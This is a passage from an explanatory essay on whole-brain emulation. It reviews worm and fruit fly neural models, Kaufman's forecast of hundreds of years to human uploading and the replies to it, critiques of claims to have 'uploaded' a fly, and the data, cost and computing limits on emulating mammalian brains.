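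This is a serious problem for OpenWorm and BAAIWorm, which fill in values on a fixed wiring diagram. One cause is extrasynaptic signalling. When the team stimulated a neuron called RID, three types of neuron responded, though the diagram shows only weak, indirect routes to them. The responses shrank or vanished in mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way, at about the same speed as other pairs. Randi and colleagues caution that neuropeptides travel by diffusion, so they may matter less in a larger brain.

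The atlas predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did, which supports Dalrymple's view that functional data are more useful than anatomy. But the worms were an engineered strain that crawls at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, so the atlas doesn't yet describe a normal worm. The same pair of neurons could also respond differently from one trial to the next, sometimes with the opposite sign. The atlas leaves out the 114 neurons outside the head, including those that drive most of the body's muscles.

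It leaves out Dalrymple's fourth step too. Randi and colleagues picked most of their targets at random, and did the modelling afterwards.

### Fitting models to the new data

Modellers have started to use these recordings. *Ensemble dynamics and information flow deduction from whole-brain imaging data* fits a model to whole-brain imaging and then performs "virtual optogenetics", in which the modeller activates a neuron in the simulation and watches the others. One example is the effect of the neuron AVER on the neuron AVAR. Randi and colleagues stimulated AVER in living worms and saw AVAR respond, so experimenters can now check simulated predictions of this kind against measurements from real worms.

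Other models make simplifications that take them away from emulation. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) predicts a worm's movements from a neural recording held back from training, which is a better test than reproducing data already used for fitting. But because each experiment records only some of the neurons, the model treats each neuron's activity as depending on behaviour and not directly on the other neurons, so it can predict movement without representing how neurons affect one another. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* (2025) does model interactions between neurons and lets them change with context, which fits the changeable neurons that Atanas and colleagues found.

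In *Scaling Properties for Artificial Neural Network Models of a Small Nervous System* (2024), Simeon, Venâncio and colleagues pooled eight sets of recordings from 284 worms and trained artificial neural networks to predict each neuron's activity two-thirds of a second ahead. With their best type of network, each doubling of the data divided the mean squared error by about 1.57. Zanichelli and colleagues note that one could use this trend to estimate how much data longer forecasts would require.

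Suppose a researcher wants a forecast nine times as long, about six seconds, to be as accurate as the current one. If the errors at each step are independent, their squares add up, so nine steps produce nine times the squared error. The error per step must then fall by a factor of nine:

ln 9 / ln 1.57 ≈ 4.9 doublings

2^4.9 ≈ 30 times the data, or about 8,500 worms

The answer depends a lot on the assumption about errors. If the errors all go in the same direction, nine steps produce 81 times the squared error of one step, and the requirement rises to nearly 10 doublings, or roughly 240,000 worms. If small errors grow exponentially, as in a chaotic system, the requirement is higher still. The calculation also assumes that the trend continues far beyond the 284 worms, that new recordings resemble the old ones, and that measurement noise doesn't limit how far the error can fall.

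Six seconds of accurate prediction would still fall short of an emulation. Simeon and colleagues trained their networks on the first half of each recording and tested them on the second half, so the results don't show how well a network would predict recordings from a new worm. The networks also received no information about what the worm was sensing. Only two of the six types did better than assuming that the next moment would be the same as the present one.

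### Proposals to finish the job

Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, propose an experiment large enough to supply the missing data. They write of earlier attempts to simulate the worm that "Data was the limiting factor all along." The 37 authors include Boyden and several of the people who worked on the recordings above.

They want to learn the input-output function of every neuron, a rule that gives its activity from the activity of the cells that influence it. They argue that existing maps give only average linear effects, which means treating the result of stimulating two neurons together as the sum of the results of stimulating each alone. But suppose neuron C fires when its input exceeds 1.5, and A and B each supply an input of 1. Stimulating either one alone doesn't make C fire, so an experimenter who tried them one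 at a time would conclude that neither affects C, although together they make it fire.

To test combinations of neurons efficiently, Haspel and colleagues would breed worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of making the light-sensitive protein. An average worm would have two such neurons, and a flash over the whole animal would activate them with no need to aim. A machine would line up ten paralysed worms at a time under a microscope that scans them about ten times a second. They estimate that one setup could process 50,000 worms a year, enough to get through the 8,500 worms of the optimistic estimate in about two months and the 240,000 of the pessimistic one in about five years.

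This replaces Dalrymple's careful choice of stimuli with sheer numbers, and it requires combining results from different animals. Combining them carelessly could produce a simulated worm that doesn't work. In the earlier table, averaging the circuit that has weights of 1 and 0.5 with the one that has −1 and −0.5 makes both weights 0, and the worm doesn't respond to touch. Haspel and colleagues are aware of this problem and plan to measure how neurons vary between worms as well as their averages. They would judge the result by comparing perhaps 1,000 simulated worms with a group of real ones.

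Michael Skuhersky, one of the 37, sets out his own version in the 2025 Asterisk essay. He would film thousands of worms with light-sheet microscopes, then use symbolic regression, which searches for equations that fit data, to work out the electrical properties of every neuron and the strength of every connection. He would count the simulation as a success if it responded to a poke or a light as a real worm does and kept behaving like one without its errors building up.

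The essay describes filming the worms but not stimulating them, so the fitting problem seems to return. Haspel and colleagues consider it essentially impossible to work out how neurons interact from their ongoing activity alone. Calcium is also a slow and indirect indicator of electrical properties. Voltage sensors would be better, and Skuhersky says researchers are still developing them for the worm. He acknowledges that his method may not account for extrasynaptic signalling, the shapes of neurons or changes over a worm's life.

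Neither proposal would measure learning. Haspel and colleagues leave it out because it takes longer than the few minutes they could spend on each worm. Their model might react to a new stimulus as a typical worm would, but it could not represent what a particular worm had learned, so it would fail the test Dalrymple set as Nemaload's goal.

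## From the worm to the human brain: the inference and the replies

Readers objected to Kaufman's October 2011 forecast of "probably hundreds of years", and in November Kaufman set out the arithmetic behind it in *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes*.

### Kaufman's estimate

The estimate combines three guesses:

- People had been trying to simulate the worm for at least 15 years, and Kaufman expected them to succeed in about ten more, which makes 25.
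- A human brain might need 100 times as much discovery and innovation as a worm.
- Early successes would attract more researchers, who might speed the work up tenfold.

25 × 100 / 10 = 250 years

Kaufman gave no data for the 100 or the 10, and the answer depends heavily on both.

| Extra difficulty | Speed-up from extra effort | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 250 |
| 10 | 10 | 25 |
| 100 | 100 | 25 |
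| 1,000 | 10 | 2,500 |

The formula also has the odd consequence that each further year without an emulated worm adds one year to the first number and therefore ten years to the answer. By 2026 people had been trying for about 30 years, so the formula would give about 300 years even if someone emulated the worm tomorrow. A disappointing decade is a reason to lengthen a forecast, but here the size of the increase depends on the ratio of two guesses.

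Kaufman explained in the comments that the 100 referred to methods, and that a team with a working worm emulation would have done about 1% of the work of developing the methods needed for a person. It can't refer to the number of neurons, since a human has about 285 million times as many as a worm. The worm is transparent, thin enough for chemicals to reach all its cells at once, and doesn't learn very much, so techniques that work on it may not carry over. Kaufman agreed that this wasn't strong evidence.

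One reader had the opposite intuition. If the hard part is understanding what individual cells do, the problem is much the same in any brain, and nobody will emulate a worm until they are close to emulating larger animals. The figure of 100 would then be far too high, and slow progress on the worm would be weak evidence of how long the next step will take.

Kaufman didn't fully trust the 250-year figure either. In the November post, he cites "huge uncertainties" and concludes only that nobody will upload a person this century.

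### Ten more years without a worm

Kaufman had expected a worm emulation by about 2021. None had appeared, and he said that year that the work was nowhere near on track. A reader asked whether he would still expect human emulation to be at least 58 years away if someone emulated a worm in 2042. He said yes, because needing more than 40 years to emulate a worm would be a bad sign for emulating the human brain.

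*No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*, the 2021 post that prompted this exchange, made the pessimistic case in its original form: two promising projects had begun in 2011, and a decade later neither had produced a working worm. It ended by repeating Kaufman's estimate of "hundreds of years". The writer apparently didn't know that Kaufman had retreated from it.

Its author then added three updates. One cited Kaufman's 2014 post on the unknown weights and Dalrymple's lack of money. Another relayed a secondhand account of a talk, which said that the necessary technology was feasible but nobody wanted to pay for it. The last cited Dalrymple's explanation of why so few people had worked on the problem, and a list of recent papers showing that things were improving. The post still has "no progress" in its title, but the updates attribute the lack of progress to how little effort was made over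 the decade rather than to failed attempts. The author later wrote that the post was a request for information and was never meant as a forecast.

### Difficulty or neglect

The updates matter because failure is only informative if people tried hard enough to have had a chance of success. Suppose that emulating a worm takes either 100 person-years of work or 10,000. If people put in only six, they will fail in both cases, so their failure gives no reason to favour the larger number. Dalrymple's guess implies at most six person-years of work from 2014 through 2017, not counting OpenWorm's volunteers and the laboratories that recorded worms for other reasons.

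A reader of the 2021 post compared emulating the worm to landing a rocket on its tail. Aircraft could land automatically by 1964, but SpaceX didn't land a rocket that way until 2015, after spending billions of dollars. Someone who watched a poorly funded laboratory fail to land a rocket in the 1970s would have been wrong to conclude that success would take centuries. Another reader pointed out that the experimental DC-X rocket had already landed on its tail in 1993, on a budget of $60 million. That correction supports the first reader's argument, since a fairly modest but properly funded project was enough. The first reader similarly argued that a forecaster in 1930 who learned that nobody had sequenced a single gene might have expected sequencing the human genome to take far longer than it did.

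Kaufman replied that this was the wrong comparison, because he was using the worm to forecast human emulation, which is more like using rocket landings to forecast a self-sustaining colony on Mars. He has a point, since a funded worm project would still leave the harder step from worm to human. But his reply doesn't support the 250-year estimate. If the 25 years mostly reflect neglect, multiplying them by a difficulty factor doesn't produce an estimate of difficulty.

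Neglect can also continue. When Kaufman asked for a better way to forecast, the same reader suggested checking whether a technology works in the laboratory, whether someone would profit from it, whether governments would obstruct it and whether it has a large market. The reader said that uploading a worm does badly on these criteria, because it would probably cost tens of millions of dollars and bring little gain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They know of no focused research organisation (a non-profit set up to finish one large technical project) for the worm.

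### Whether the worm is unusually hard

Kaufman's inference relies on the assumption that the worm is the easiest case to emulate. Hayworth doubted this in 2011 and told Kaufman that a well-understood part of a mammal's brain might be far easier. He suggested the retina, which biologists already had good models of, and where they could often tell from a cell's appearance whether its synapses excite or inhibit.

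Larson disagreed. He pointed out that nobody had a connectome of the retina, and that biologists still argued about its cell types, while every neuron in the worm has a name. Calcium imaging was also far cheaper in the worm, and a biologist could switch off a worm's gene by feeding it the right RNA, whereas making a new mouse mutant took months. He thought the inputs and outputs of a piece of mammalian brain were much harder to control than those of a whole worm.

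Both had a point. Zanichelli and colleagues list the worm's low costs and the similarity between individuals among its advantages, but warn that its graded signals and heavy signalling outside the synapses make it hard to extrapolate to other animals. The worm is also hard to track as it moves. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), notes that a crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its width every second, while its body bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow. Schons says the best recordings of freely moving worms capture less than a third of the neurons. That seems too low, since Atanas's team recorded an average of 143 of the 302.

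Small errors in modelling individual neurons might also matter less in larger brains. A reader of a 2026 essay about fruit flies argued that each neuron in a tiny nervous system has its own job, while neurons in a large one are more interchangeable. The argument holds if the errors are independent. Suppose a neuron adds up 10,000 equal inputs and the model gets each one wrong by about 30%. Independent errors mostly cancel, so the total is off by about 0.3% (30% divided by the square root of 10,000). If the model makes the same mistake about every input, the total is off by the full 30%. Another reader gave LSD as an example of a systematic change, because a tiny amount changes signalling throughout the brain and drastically alters a person's experience. A model that leaves out neuropeptides could make a systematic error of this kind.

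Whatever makes the worm awkward, recording a large brain is harder. In mice, researchers have recorded about a million neurons twice a second, or 2 million measurements per second. Schons estimates that full coverage of a human brain would take 17.2 trillion (86 billion neurons, 200 times a second), which is 8.6 million times as many. He says recording rates have risen about a thousandfold in 40 years. At that pace the gap would take about 90 years to close:

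log(8.6 million) / log(1,000) × 40 ≈ 92 years

Even this assumes that it is physically possible. Zanichelli and colleagues report that light-based methods for controlling neurons reach only 1 to 1.3 millimetres into a mouse's brain, and a human brain is about 93 millimetres high. Optical recording of single neurons isn't currently possible in people. During brain surgery, researchers have recorded up to about 100 human neurons at once with a thin probe, usually for 10 to 20 minutes.

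Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose that researchers first learn how structure determines function in small animals, where they can measure both, and then use that knowledge to infer function from scans of dead mammalian tissue. This makes small animals more important to human timelines, because the plan depends on structure predicting function. The signal propagation atlas showed that structure predicts function badly in the worm, but results from the fruit fly are more encouraging.

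### The fruit fly

In October 2024, a consortium called FlyWire published a connectome of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues published a working model based on it the same year. (Shiu is also a co-author of the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues.)

The model is very simple. Every neuron adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, and all neurons have the same electrical properties. Shiu's team set the strength of each connection by counting synapses, and used the sending neuron's predicted transmitter to decide whether the connection was excitatory or inhibitory. They fitted only one number, which scales the strength of every synapse. They adjusted it until activating the sugar-sensing neurons made a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then tested the model against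 164 experimental results, mostly on feeding and on grooming the antennae, and it matched 91% of them.

This is better evidence than any worm model has produced, because one adjustable number leaves little room for the fitting problem that affects BAAIWorm. But the evidence covers a narrow range of behaviour, and biologists already understood both circuits well. The simulated neurons are silent unless something stimulates them, and the model has no gap junctions and no learning. It includes about 127,400 neurons, or 91% of the brain's neurons, which passes the 90% threshold for a minimal brain emulation but not the 95% one. It also gives every neuron the same properties, which probably fails the requirement for diverse cell types.

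A model of the fly's visual system bears on Hayworth's suggestion about the retina. Lappalainen and colleagues built it from partial connectomes and trained it to detect motion in film clips, and it reproduced known responses of real neurons. It did much worse when they removed the correct wiring or connection signs. BAAIWorm still lacks a control with the wrong wiring.

The step from these models to a whole fly has caused more argument. In March 2026, Eon Systems announced a fly that used Shiu's brain model, and the company's video showed it walking, grooming and feeding. Andregg (2026), who runs Eon, reported "91% behavior accuracy" for the fly in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. That figure appears to come from the 164 tests of Shiu's model, which had no body. Andregg acknowledged that the team couldn't trace the real motor neurons, because the FlyWire scan left out the body, and that the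 fly couldn't form long-term memories.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay posted on LessWrong later that month, explains how the demonstration worked:

1. The simulated fly touches sugar or gets dust on its antennae, which activates sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. Eon's software reads a few hand-picked neurons and turns their activity into a command such as "walk forward" or "groom".
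4. A controller that already knows how to walk and groom moves the body, and the loop repeats.

The essay points out that the video would look much the same if the connectome were replaced by a short script that made the fly groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk. Like the worm network in the fly's body, the demonstration can't show whether the brain model is right. Andregg told The Verge that uploading comes in levels. The essay replies that by this standard Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon used it, and that the word "upload" no longer means much.

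A newer connectome removes one of Eon's excuses. It covers a male fly's brain and its nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, with about 166,000 neurons. Hobbyists soon used it to play Doom, control a robot and play Beat Saber, a game of slashing blocks in time to music. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind these demonstrations and found that most of them don't form a genuine loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber model had been trained so heavily on one song that it couldn't play others, and it made little use of visual input. In other cases, Mineault writes, "the connectome is beside the point" because the programmers had added so much trainable software.

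"We have not uploaded flies," Mineault writes, and running a full loop through an intact connectome is still a research problem. Nobody has trained a fly, scanned it and shown that its copy remembers the training, which is the test Kaufman asked for in worms. But researchers had a useful model of most of the fly's brain within months of its connectome, and they still lack a comparable model of the worm after 40 years. The worm therefore seems to be a poor guide to how long other small brains will take, because it suggests too long a wait.

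### Whether AI will speed up the work

AI has already changed the economics of mapping brains. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, estimated that a mouse connectome would cost $200 to 300 million to image and another $7 to 21 billion to proofread, meaning that people would check the computer's tracing of each neuron. Google Research has since released PATHFINDER, an AI system that speeds up proofreading by a reported 84 times. If the cost fell by the same factor, the totals would change as follows:

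| | Imaging | Proofreading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 estimate | $0.2–0.3 billion | $7–21 billion | $7.2–21.3 billion |
| With proofreading 84 times cheaper | $0.2–0.3 billion | $0.08–0.25 billion | $0.28–0.55 billion |

The total cost falls by a factor of 25 to 39. Even free proofreading would then cut the remaining cost by less than half, because the rest goes to microscopes and the people who run them.

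Schons expects this pattern to hold more widely. He thinks AI will greatly speed up some steps, but doubts that the gains will multiply through a process with dozens of interdependent stages. Much of the work is handling tissue, and chemistry and physics limit how fast that can be done. For example, expanding a brain sample so that an ordinary microscope can resolve its synapses takes four to five days, no matter how good the image-analysis software is.

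Many of these steps can run in parallel, which weakens the physical argument. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that twenty of the fastest electron microscopes would need about four years to scan a mouse's brain. A human brain is roughly 2,400 times larger, so scanning one would take 192,000 microscope-years. Finishing in ten years would require 19,200 microscopes, which at $0.5 million to $10 million each would cost about $10 billion to $190 billion. How long scanning takes therefore depends mostly on money, and AI could bring an emulation closer by designing cheaper instruments or by making society rich enough to afford them.

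Other steps have to happen in sequence. Measuring how a synapse changes over a month takes a month, and a sensible team would test its methods on a mouse brain before using them on a human one. AI would help most if it could replace measurements by predicting a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules. Schons calls that approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored, and the AI would still need to be trained and tested on recordings from living animals.

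### Data and computing in larger brains

Computing is a small matter for a worm, but not for a human. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse neuron, with its synapses, needs 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons need the same, 86 billion of them require:

- **Processing:** 26 to 344 quadrillion operations per second, or about 260 to 3,400 graphics processors that each perform 100 trillion.
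- **Memory:** 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes, or about 4,500 to 9,000 processors that each hold 288 gigabytes.

Memory runs out before processing power does. The processors must also exchange signals constantly, and can spend much of their time waiting for one another. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore name memory and the connections between processors as the main hardware limits on emulating mammalian brains.

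In the largest attempt so far, published in 2024, Lu and colleagues at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics processors. The simulation ran between 65 and about 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. At the slowest speed, simulating one day would take about four months.

Better hardware would not have made it an emulation, because Lu's team lacked data on the brain's wiring. They inferred the wiring from brain scans with a resolution of about three millimetres, far too coarse to show individual neurons or synapses. They also gave each neuron several times fewer synapses than a real one has. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore call the lack of data the "more fundamental" limit, even for mammals.

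The two limits are also connected, because the computing power required depends on how much detail a faithful model needs, and only experiments can settle that. Kaufman's 2011 post cites an estimate of 10²² operations per second for a human brain at the level of electrophysiology, while Schons gives about 10¹⁹ for much simpler neurons. If a faithful model needs far more detail than current models include, computing could become a serious obstacle after all.

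Schons, who led the 2025 report, thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young zebrafish's, within three to eight years for about $100 million. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could easily take another ten years and the human another 20 to 50.

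The human budget looks low, because elsewhere in the essay Schons estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion. His dates conflict with Kaufman's less than they seem to, because Kaufman was asking when someone could upload a person. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would be generic brains without any particular person's memories. He regards uploading a person as a further and more speculative step.
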